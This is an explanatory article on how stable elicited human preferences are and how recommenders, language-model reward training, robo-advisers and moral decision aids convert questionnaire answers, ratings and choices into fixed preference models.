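# The stability of elicited human preferences in personalised AI systems

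## What elicited preferences are and how they can be unstable

An elicited preference is one inferred from a person's answers or choices in a procedure designed to reveal it. This procedure, called an elicitation, may be a questionnaire, a star rating, a choice between two products or a request to name a price. Recommender systems, automated financial advisers, language models and medical decision aids all depend on elicited preferences. Psychologists have known since the late 1960s that the same person often answers differently when the form of the answer changes. Later work found that answers also vary with the wording of the question, the other options on offer and the day. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these changes.

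Ruth, a hypothetical investor, has £50,000 to put away and signs up with an automated adviser. On Monday she starts its questionnaire. One question asks her to rate herself on a standard scale, which *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes as running from "not at all willing to take risks" to "very willing to take risks". She marks 7 out of 10. Another asks whether she would hold a fund that made money in eight of the past ten years, and she says yes. She stops before finishing and starts again on Thursday. This time she marks 5. The company has meanwhile reworded the other question to say that the fund "lost money in two of the past ten years". The facts are the same, because the fund had no flat years, but Ruth now says no. A simple adviser might put 80% of her money in shares based on Monday's answers and 40% based on Thursday's. If share prices then fell by 30%,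 she would lose £12,000 on the Monday portfolio and £6,000 on the Thursday one.

All of these answers are stated preferences, meaning what a person says she wants. If the company had instead looked at her bank records and found that she keeps all her money in a savings account, it would have inferred a revealed preference, meaning what her choices suggest she wants. Economists first used "revealed preference" for behaviour in real markets, and *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* follows that usage, counting even a choice as stated if the market is hypothetical. Mata and colleagues, however, treat choices between lotteries in a laboratory as revealed. They also report that stated and revealed measures often agree poorly, which matters more than how a particular measure is labelled.

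Utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an option, and it need not equal the amount of money involved. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) use the example of a choice between a sure $800 and an 85% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $850 on average, so somebody who takes the $800 is risk averse. A utility function can represent this preference. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $800 has a utility of about 28.3, which is higher than the gamble's expected utility of 0.85 × 31.6, or about 26.9.

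Such a function can represent Ruth's preferences only if her ordering of the options stays the same while the adviser measures it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) divides this requirement into description invariance and procedure invariance. Description invariance means that the ordering doesn't change between equivalent descriptions of the options, and procedure invariance means that it doesn't change between equivalent methods of asking. Ruth's answers about the fund violate description invariance because she wants it under one description but not under another, so no single utility function can represent them.

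### Four kinds of stability

| Stability | What changes between askings | Example of an unstable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The day | Ruth marks 7 on Monday and 5 on Thursday. |
| Across wordings | The description, with the facts unchanged (a framing effect) | She accepts the fund that "made money in eight years" and refuses the one that "lost money in two". |
| Across response formats | The form of the answer, such as a choice, rating, ranking or price | She chooses a bond fund over a share fund, then puts a higher price on the share fund. |
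| Across sets of options | The other options shown, or their order (a context effect) | She prefers fund B to fund A until the adviser adds a worse version of A, then picks A. |

Adding an option that hardly anybody wants can change which of the other options people choose. Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, give the example of two laptops, one with 2.0 GB of memory and a 1.3 GHz processor, the other with 1.0 GB and 2.1 GHz. Hardly anybody would want a third laptop with 1.7 GB and 1.3 GHz, since the first has more memory and the same speed, but in experiments of this type adding it makes people more likely to choose the first. Choices about money can also depend on the other options offered. *Problem Gambling 'Fuelled on the Fly'* describes work by Kusev and colleagues in which a well-known pattern of risk preferences appeared when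 the experimenters spaced the sure amounts on offer unevenly, but not when they spaced them evenly.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another because each test varies only one thing. If a question's wording pushes Ruth towards yes, it does so on both Monday and Thursday, so her answers look consistent.

Preferences that are stable when a question is repeated can be much less stable when it is reworded. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people judged the importance of ten life values twice, minutes apart, by repeatedly picking the most and least important from short lists. Two thirds saw the same labels both times. For the rest the labels changed, for example from "benevolence" to "helpful, honest, forgiving". Agreement between the two orderings, measured by Kendall's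 tau (1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other), averaged 0.82 with the same labels and 0.41 with changed ones. Ignoring ties, this means about 91% of pairs kept their order with the same labels and about 70% with changed ones. A designer who only repeated the test with the same labels would have missed this drop. The labels were not perfect synonyms ("security" became "clean, national security, social order"), so some people in the changed-label group were probably answering a slightly different question.

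Answers can also change over time while staying consistent across wordings and formats. If Ruth loses her job on Wednesday, her answers may drop by the same amount in every wording and format. The most likely explanation is a preference change, a lasting change in what she wants.

### Latent preferences, reported with error

On one account Ruth has a latent preference: an attitude to risk that existed before Monday and that she reports with some error. Random utility models turn this into mathematics. Each option has a fixed value *V* for her, plus a random part that varies from one answer to the next, and she picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. With the usual assumption about the random part, the chance that she picks A over B is

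P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

When the two values are equal, she picks A half the time. A difference of 1.1 raises that to 75%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Inconsistent choices are therefore compatible with the model, and their rate measures how close the options are in value. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the human feedback used to train language models may not reflect genuine preferences, but it accepts this reading for some answers. If a person picks A in 75% of contexts, the paper treats that as a weak preference and accepts that training a model on it can be defensible.

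*Using stated preference methods to facilitate knowledge translation in implementation science*, a commentary from health research, attributes departures from rational choice to random factors, including some that nobody observed or measured. An unrecorded change in a question's wording is therefore counted in the error term, even though its effect isn't random.

The economist Charles Plott proposed a second version of the latent account in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis is that people have coherent preferences and, with enough practice and incentive, come to make choices that express them, even though their early answers to an unfamiliar task can be badly biased. On this account, Ruth's 7 and her 5 would both be beginner's guesses, and her real tolerance for risk would show after she had lived through a few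 falling markets. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish this discovery from acquired taste, where experience gives a person a preference she did not have before, although the two look much alike from outside.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that the hypothesis appears to shield the standard theory from contrary evidence, because a defender can always say that the participants lacked practice. So the useful experiments are those that supply the practice, and their results conflict:

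- *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* reports a laboratory experiment with 62 participants who faced similar decisions repeatedly, with feedback and incentives. They became more sensitive to probabilities, as Plott's hypothesis predicts.
- Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls a series of tests in which he and his colleagues gave people repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in markets. Violations of the standard theory often persisted.
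- Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, ran repeated markets and found one anomaly fading while another held. The gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to part with it shrank. Preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet but prices the other higher, did not decay.

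Experimenters have removed preference reversals, but Slovic's review attributes this to a combination of repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Some of those experiments used trades to exploit participants' inconsistent choices until the participants lost money. Loomes and colleagues object that ordinary people are rarely exploited this way outside a confidence trick. People saving for retirement get little feedback, and it is slow and ambiguous, so it is risky to assume that they have already discovered their preferences when they fill in an investment questionnaire.

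According to Sugden, Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's method because it treated rational choices as self-explanatory and used psychology only to explain mistakes. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance on clear days too. By the same reasoning, whatever produces Ruth's odd answers probably also contributes to her sensible ones.

### Preferences formed while answering

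On the rival account, people construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Slovic illustrates this with a borrowed story about a baseball umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them". In his summary, which draws on the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, people facing an important and perhaps unfamiliar decision use shortcuts rather than reading their preferences off a master list. They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, let the most prominent attribute decide, or ignore whatever the options have in common. Ruth might have started from the middle of the scale and moved up two points because a colleague had mentioned a good year in shares, whereas nobody had mentioned shares to her on Thursday.

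Changing her preference when a choice is worded differently does not make a customer irrational. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that people must construct preferences at least some of the time, and that what matters is whether they do so reasonably. Traditional tests of coherence assume that the context of a choice carries no relevant information, but sometimes it does. For example, a customer who reads "lost money in two of the past ten years" may fairly suspect that the company is warning her against the investment.

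Researchers disagree about how often people construct preferences when asked for them. Slovic limits his claim to complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, which excludes many everyday choices. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary from marketing research, argues that many real-world preferences are inherent or stable and that laboratory experiments risk overstating construction. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* gives this view some support from the valuation of health states, where one might expect construction to be common. It found little evidence that reflection changed people's preferences, and suggests that only a minority may develop them during elicitation.

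Constructed preferences sometimes last, so a consistent answer a week later does not show that the preference existed before the first question. Shen and Liu cite one study in which such preferences lasted for years and another in which they receded within minutes. In their first experiment, students chose products in six categories. Some saw two options in each category, and others saw the same two plus a decoy like the inferior laptop. About five minutes later, they all chose again from the original pair plus a middle option. Students who had seen decoys took the middle option 31% of the time, against 47% for those who had not. The decoys seem to have left students with firmer views about the products, although earlier work by Amir and Levav suggested the opposite.

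### Answers with no preference behind them

Some people answer a question without having any opinion on it. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. The classic evidence comes from Converse (1964), who used a survey that asked the same American adults the same policy questions three times, at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report a similar pattern over only six months, with between 45% and 55% of people repeating their answer when about 30% would have done so by chance.

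Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, answers four years apart would have agreed less than answers two years apart. He concluded that the public consisted of two groups, one whose views never changed and one that answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, and he allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds.

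Thirteen in 20 people would take the same side in two interviews if, as Converse believed, some people hold firm views and the rest answer at random. With 30% in the first group and 70% in the second, half of the second group would repeat their answer by chance. The same figure would result if everybody had a latent leaning and gave the answer it favoured 77.4% of the time. A third interview cannot distinguish these explanations, because under both of them just under half of people would take the same side all three times. Other evidence favours Converse's reading. People who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the set questions about it, so the questions worked well enough for anybody who had a view.

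### What repeating the question recovers

More repetitions would separate those two explanations. Converse's model predicts that about 30% of people would give the same answer in all of ten independent askings, while the universal leaning predicts about 8%. Both figures depend on people not repeating answers they remember, which they may well do if the gaps between askings are short.

Averaging repeated ratings gives a more precise estimate of a latent preference. If Ruth's ratings scatter around a true value of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of nine independent ratings has a standard error of 0.5. In Plott's version, the early ratings also deserve less weight, and the differences between wordings and formats should fade as she gains experience.

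A constructed preference behaves differently, because the average depends on how the question is worded. Suppose that Ruth accepts the fund 90% of the time when it "made money in eight years" and 30% of the time when it "lost money in two". If the company uses the favourable wording three times out of four, her average acceptance settles at 75%. If it uses the unfavourable wording that often, the average settles at 45%. Asking her more often makes each figure more precise but does not remove the difference between them, which comes entirely from the company's choice of wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept 75% as a weak preference when the variation reflects considerations that a person legitimately weighs differently from one context to the next, but not when it tracks surface wording or the order of presentation. The percentage alone does not show which kind of variation produced it.

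People's answers can also change when they are asked repeatedly. Loomes and colleagues describe "shaping", in which people in repeated markets revise their valuations towards the prices they have just seen, even when those prices carry no relevant information. If an adviser displays a suggested risk level before each new questionnaire, Ruth's ratings may converge towards that level, and a designer could easily conclude that she was discovering what she prefers.

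A designer who believes that users already hold latent preferences should therefore ask more questions of the same kind. A designer who suspects that users construct preferences as they answer should vary the wording and format and record which version produced each answer, because without that record the effects of the versions cannot be separated once the answers are averaged. Slovic and his colleagues went further, advising people who design surveys that put a value on the environment to work as architects who help respondents build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists digging for one. When a user has no existing preference (a non-attitude), the average of many yes-or-no answers drifts towards 50%, and the system stores the same number as it would for someone who had thought hard and found the two options equally good.

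## How systems turn answers into fixed preferences

Many common designs store who answered, what the options were and what the answer was, but not how the question was worded. They then search for one fixed set of numbers that best explains those answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice across AI training. Developers represent human preferences with a single reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them, and hold it constant. Carroll and colleagues consider this convenient but unrealistic.

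### Rating-based recommenders

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the methods behind their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. The data form a large table with users along one side and films along the other. Most cells are empty, because anybody rates only a few films. To fill a cell, the program predicts

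predicted rating = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the mean of all ratings, b_i is how far film i's ratings tend to be above or below that mean, and b_u is the same measure for user u's ratings. The last term multiplies two vectors (lists of numbers) entry by entry and adds the results. The film's vector q_i places it on perhaps 20 to 100 dimensions, such as how serious it is, and the user's vector p_u measures how much that user likes each one.

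In Koren and colleagues' example, the mean rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more, and Joe, a critical user, gives 0.3 less than average, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with Joe at (0.8, −0.5) and *Titanic* at (0.5, 0.2). The last term is then (0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3, which raises the prediction to 4.2.

The company loses the time and context of each rating when it builds the table. Joe has one cell for *Titanic*, so if he gives it five stars in March and three in June, the company must overwrite the first rating or average the two. The cell doesn't record the wording of the question or the film Joe rated just before. One common fitting method then goes through the known ratings one at a time, compares each with the predicted rating and adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce the error. If Joe gives a low rating because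 he is tired, his vector changes exactly as it would if he disliked the film.

Koren and colleagues knew that this was a simplification. They note that people rate films relative to others they have recently rated, that a user's idea of an average film can slip from four stars to three, and that a different member of the household may start doing the rating. Tastes change too, and a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. Their time-aware version therefore lets three of the terms depend on the date t:

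predicted rating at t = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

*Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) explains that Koren built the changing user vector from a stationary part, a gradual drift and an adjustment for the particular day. *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025) refines the idea by adding absolute time as a factor. But the date of an answer doesn't show how the question was worded. If a site changes its prompt from "How much did you enjoy it?" to "How good was it?", the time-dependent terms will absorb the resulting change in ratings, and thousands of people will seem to have changed their standards or tastes in the same week.

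Some of the largest services now use sequential recommenders, which treat a person's history as an ordered series of events and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (2026) writes the target as

P(next item, next action | past items and actions, user)

where an action might be a click, a purchase or a dislike. Netflix trains a model of this type on 2 trillion units of behaviour data per training cycle, according to Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes another system, which serves an average of 400 million daily users across search, advertising and recommendation.

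Order and recency matter a lot in these models. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on short-horizon viewing fell by 31% when predictions were a day old and by 41% when they were two days old. Part of that loss is probably unrelated to taste, since the person may already have watched the top title on the list by then. Predictions of long-horizon taste changed by at most 4%.

Sequential recommenders allow for users who change, but most still assume that people's actions show what they want. The feed on X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted engagements such as likes, replies and shares, according to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the published description of its code. A correctly predicted reply counts as a success whether the user was pleased or angry. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) notes that anger can lead people to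 reply to things they don't value, and that people also click to find out more and watch addictive videos out of temptation. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) finds that clicks often reflect uncertainty or dissatisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) argues that when people's preferences conflict internally, even the most sophisticated model of engagement will serve them poorly unless it allows for the conflict.

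Clicks also lose their context when systems log them. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a news app whose readers could reach a story through recommendations, headlines, category tabs, search or notifications. Where the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, the list contained 11.29% of the articles people clicked, against 9.13% for a baseline matched by date. Many clicks came through other routes. Someone who taps a breaking-news alert may have no particular interest in its subject, but a log that stores only the item and the action records that tap the same way as a click on a search result.

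As a partial remedy, Koren and colleagues propose giving more weight to actions that a person repeats, because one-off events often have causes unrelated to preference. This should help with accidental clicks, but it won't help with habits that people regret, since those recur too.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often collect choices instead of star ratings. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, on the assumption that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

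P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the score. This is the random utility formula from the previous section, with scores in place of values. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the basic method, each record holds only a prompt, a winner and a loser. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model fitted to such records reproduces the share of votes each answer received, so the majority's taste is treated as everyone's. The model also averages one person's answers to different wordings. If Ruth picks a long answer over a short one 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, and the two wordings appear equally often, the model stores a single score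 gap of 0.41, which wrongly predicts 60% for both.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself. For each comparison, training tries to reduce

−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

where y₁ is the winner, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The term β log(π/π₀) does the work of the score, so an answer scores highly if training has made it much more probable than it used to be. Take β = 0.1. Doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's gives a predicted preference of only 53%. To match somebody who picks the winner 75% of the time, training has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. (This is less dramatic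 than it sounds, because these are probabilities of whole passages of text.)

Nothing in this formula identifies the person who chose. Li and colleagues add a user embedding, a list of numbers that the program learns for each user and combines with the prompt. The quantity to reduce becomes

α × (DPO loss with the user's own embedding) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic embedding)

where α sets the balance between the two. The generic embedding captures what users have in common, and the system falls back on it for people it has no data about.

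Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tried this method on 530 people who had rated language models' answers two years earlier, and it only narrowly beat training on everybody's pooled answers. The original participants had rated up to four answers side by side on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The formula uses only a winner and a loser, so it counts a narrow win as much as a large one and ignores the other answers on the screen. It also ignores when the ratings were made, so when the participants returned, the personalised model still represented them by what they had preferred two years before.

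A related design is almost identical to the film recommender. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by multiplying a vector for the user by a vector of the answer's features, then puts the difference between two answers' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same structure, with shared directions and one set of weights per user.

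*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) explicitly assumes that each user's hidden preference vector stays fixed throughout the session and that the same formula governs every choice. The preferred style can still vary with the question, so a student may want a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a calculation. The users in the experiment were language models playing students with fixed written profiles, so the results can't show what happens when a real student changes her mind halfway through a session.

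Commercial products mostly use a simpler method. According to Kirk and colleagues, they typically insert text about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the conversation. The researchers built one such profile by having GPT-4o briefly summarise a participant's demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations. Unlike a vector, text could record the circumstances of an answer, for example "preferred short answers in March, when asked on a phone". A summary containing only "prefers short answers" loses them as completely as a vector does.

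### Automated investment advice

Ruth's investment adviser has to turn her questionnaire answers into a portfolio. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Wealthfront, an early robo-adviser, did this. The company asked customers how they would react to a large market fall, and whether they cared more about maximising gains, minimising losses or both equally. It combined their answers with facts such as years to retirement into a single measure of risk.

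In textbook form that measure becomes a risk-aversion number g, which is higher for more cautious people. Let w be the share of Ruth's money in stocks, m the expected return on stocks above the risk-free rate, and s² the variance of that return. The adviser chooses w to maximise

w × m − (g/2) × w² × s²

The first part is the expected gain and the second is a penalty for risk. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

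share in stocks = m / (g × s²)

Suppose stocks return 5% more than the risk-free rate and have a volatility of 18%, so the variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. With g = 2, the share in stocks is 0.05 / 0.0648, or 77%. With g = 4, it is 39%. Doubling g always halves the share. Ruth's portfolios of 80% on Monday and 40% on Thursday correspond to g of about 1.9 and 3.9, which is not a large change for a number based on a few multiple-choice questions.

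We can also use the formula to calculate the loss from getting g wrong. Suppose Ruth's true value is 4 but the adviser uses 2 and puts 77% of her £50,000 in stocks. Her expected extra gain is 3.86% a year and her risk penalty is also 3.86%, so by her own standard she is no better off than if she had kept it all in the risk-free asset. Compared with the right portfolio, she loses £482 a year. If the adviser makes the opposite mistake and puts 39% in stocks when her true value is 2, she loses only about £241 a year. An adviser who can't tell which of two answers to believe therefore has some reason to favour the more cautious one.

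The program loses the wording of the questions when it converts ticks into points, because "yes" to a fund that "made money in eight years" scores the same as "yes" to one that "lost money in two". It loses the timing of the answers when it settles on g, because the formula takes only one value for g. If the company averages Ruth's two results to get g = 3, she ends up with 51% in stocks, a share that neither set of answers produced. The choice of questionnaire also affects the result. Alsabah and colleagues cite an experiment by Yook and Everett in which six standard questionnaires gave poorly correlated results for the same investors.

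Alsabah and colleagues would replace the questionnaire with observed portfolio choices. They let risk aversion differ between market conditions, and they model each choice as reflecting the investor's true risk aversion plus an error that averages zero. This assumption suits an investor who is sometimes stressed and sometimes calm. It doesn't fit a questionnaire that makes everyone seem more willing to take risks than they are, because those errors don't average zero, although the researchers say their analysis extends easily to consistent bias.

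More recent designs still assume a true preference behind the answers. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) assumes each user has one true utility function that the adviser can't observe. Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, accept that risk preferences may change over time and that clients struggle to state them as a single number, so their adviser updates its estimate from clients' scores of its recommendations. The adviser still represents each client by a single risk-aversion number at any given time.

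### Moral decision aids

Some researchers want software to learn people's moral judgements, for instance about which of two patients should get a kidney. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one such comparison, between two patients who would each gain 25 years of life. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. The software usually assumes that the respondent weights each feature, adds up the results for each patient and picks the patient with the higher total.

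Dozens of these questions are tiring, so designers turn to active learning, in which the program picks each question in light of the earlier answers:

1. The program selects the pair of patients whose comparison it expects to be most informative.
2. The respondent chooses one of them.
3. The program refits the weights to all the answers so far and returns to step 1.

One version picks the pair whose scores are closest under the current weights. A Bayesian version keeps a range of plausible preferences and picks the pair expected to narrow that range most.

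Keswani and colleagues list three assumptions behind this approach. Preferences must be stable over time and unaffected by the sequence of questions. The program must be searching among the right kind of models. It may not be if, for example, the respondent cares about dependents only when the patient is young. The answers must also contain limited noise. Keswani and colleagues doubt that moral judgements meet these conditions, partly because people facing unfamiliar dilemmas often form their preferences during the first few choices.

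In the other three systems an early mistake is one bad data point among many, but in this one it also affects which data the program collects next. For example, a simplified program might estimate how many extra years of waiting, between 0 and 16, would outweigh five extra years of life for a respondent whose settled answer would be 12. It first asks her to choose between a patient who has waited eight years longer and one who would gain five more years of life. She is still getting used to the task and picks the patient who has waited longer. The program therefore places her threshold below 8 and asks about 4, then 6, then 7, then 7.5. She answers all of these in line with her settled view, but the estimate can't rise above 8. Random questions would have fallen between 8 and 12 a quarter of the time, and any one of those would have exposed the mistake.

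Real programs handle changes in preference better because they refit to all the answers, so Keswani and colleagues ran simulations to measure the remaining damage. Each simulated respondent answered up to 50 questions and changed preferences once, after about 10, 20 or 30. Before the change, active learning always predicted choices better than random questioning did. Afterwards, the result depended on how many features the patients had. With five features, the Bayesian version overtook random questioning again within about 20 questions, even when the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a drastic change, both versions of active learning did no better than random questioning and sometimes did worse. They would recover eventually, but the extra questions would defeat the purpose for a designer who chose active learning to ask fewer.

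The results also depended on the type of noise. When the simulated respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes in comparing two patients, the Bayesian version kept its advantage. When the weights varied from question to question, active learning gained almost nothing over random questioning in most cases. The first kind of noise fits a latent preference reported with error, and the second is closer to a preference that people construct afresh each time. The case for active learning therefore depends partly on which account of preference is right for the task.

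Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but the designer must know in advance that early answers are unreliable. Their simulations use simple artificial respondents, so they can't establish exact thresholds. The mechanism also applies outside moral questions. Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each question based on the user's earlier answers, so unsettled early answers could mislead a chatbot in the same way.

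### When a fixed preference is good enough

Assuming a fixed preference is defensible when a person finds one option clearly better, because a modest shift in mood or wording rarely changes the choice. If the wording moves a Bradley-Terry score gap of 3 by 0.5 in either direction, the person still picks the better option between 92% and 97% of the time. With a gap of 0.2, the person picks the better option 55% of the time, and the same shift can move that figure to between 43% and 67%, which is enough to reverse the system's recommendation. Li and colleagues offer a similar defence of the related assumption that everybody shares the same preferences, saying that it may be reasonable for topics such as factuality and safety.

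The other argument is that most users supply too little data to track how their preferences change. A recommender with 50 numbers per user needs 600 if it fits a separate vector for each month of the year, and most users supply few ratings. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) assumes that tastes drift, but still argues that simple time windows, which discard old answers, lose too much signal. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues can estimate a user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, whereas training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of answers. Few people would answer that many questions, and the preferences of those who did might well change before they finished.

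Both arguments are sound, but the first applies to fewer cases than it seems to. When one answer is better for nearly everybody, a system hardly needs a user profile. Profiles matter most where people disagree, as they do about style or risk, and some of those choices will be close for the person making them. A sensible compromise is to fit the fixed model but store the date, the wording and the full set of options with each answer. This is easy to do, requires no extra questions, and lets the designer check later whether the fixed model was a good approximation.

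## How the way of asking changes the answer

A designer who records how each question was asked can look later for how the method affected the answers, but choosing well at the start takes less work. The designer chooses the form of the answer, the wording, the options and their order, and whatever else is on the screen. All of these can change what people answer, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

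### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- **Bet P:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Bet $:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In one experiment, 173 students chose between two bets in each of several pairs. In one pair, bet P offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for P and $3.94 for the $ bet. About an hour after choosing, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play P should ask more for P, but 127 of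 the students asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen P. This pattern is called a preference reversal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one with buying prices and one with real money. The percentages in the table are calculated from the choices and prices they report.

| Experiment | After choosing P, priced $ higher | After choosing $, priced P higher |
|---|---|---|
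| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The last experiment had only 14 students, who saw every pair three times. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among customers of a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis) were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but they still found the reversals.

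Carelessness can't fully explain the reversals. In the first experiment, students favoured the P bet in 51% of pairs when choosing but only 12% when pricing. Careless pricing would have moved the second figure towards 50%. Randomness still plays a part, and Collins and James (2015) argue that response format and random choice together explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55). This ratio had no relation to their choices (−0.03), which depended on the possible losses instead. Eye-tracking research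 has since found that people look more at the probabilities when they choose and more at the amounts when they bid.

The type of price also matters. Selling prices for the $ bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices for a different set of bets averaged 4 cents below expected value. A designer who wants to predict choices from a menu should therefore collect choices from a menu. If the system must also learn from prices, its model needs a separate adjustment for each format, or it will overrate options with large, unlikely payoffs.

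### Six measures of risk preference

Investment advisers face the same problem, because there are many ways to measure appetite for risk. Researchers in Basel and Berlin had 1,507 people aged 20 to 36 complete six tasks with real money at stake. In one, each pump of a virtual balloon earned money until the balloon burst. In another, participants turned over cards and won money until they stopped or hit a losing card. In the other four, they chose between lotteries presented in different ways.

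Only 13% of participants got the same risk classification from all six tasks, compared with about 9% when the researchers randomly shuffled the results among participants. The balloon task classified every participant as risk averse, while the card task classified only 21% that way.

The researchers also found only weak evidence that people keep their rank across tasks, with the boldest person in one task also among the boldest in the others. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean an identical order. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.34 means that, of any two people, the one who took more risk in one task also took more risk in the other about 62% of the time. At 0.06 the figure is 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

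The obvious explanations accounted for little of this inconsistency. Differences in participants' statistical numeracy did not significantly affect it, and the overall results changed little after correcting for measurement error or allowing for what people learned about the balloons during the task.

The researchers then fitted a richer model, prospect theory, to each person's choices in three of the tasks. It allows people to distort probabilities and to weigh losses differently from gains. The typical participant gave losses 1.36 and 1.64 times the weight of equal gains in the two lottery tasks, but 0.43 times in the card task. The participants estimated to be most loss averse in one task were hardly more likely than others to be so in another.

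Participants seem to have changed how they made decisions as well as how much risk they took. The researchers compared how well prospect theory, expected utility theory and a model of random choice fitted each person's decisions. The same model fitted best in all three tasks for only 17% of people. The random model fitted best for 36% of people in the card task but for 2% in one of the lottery tasks.

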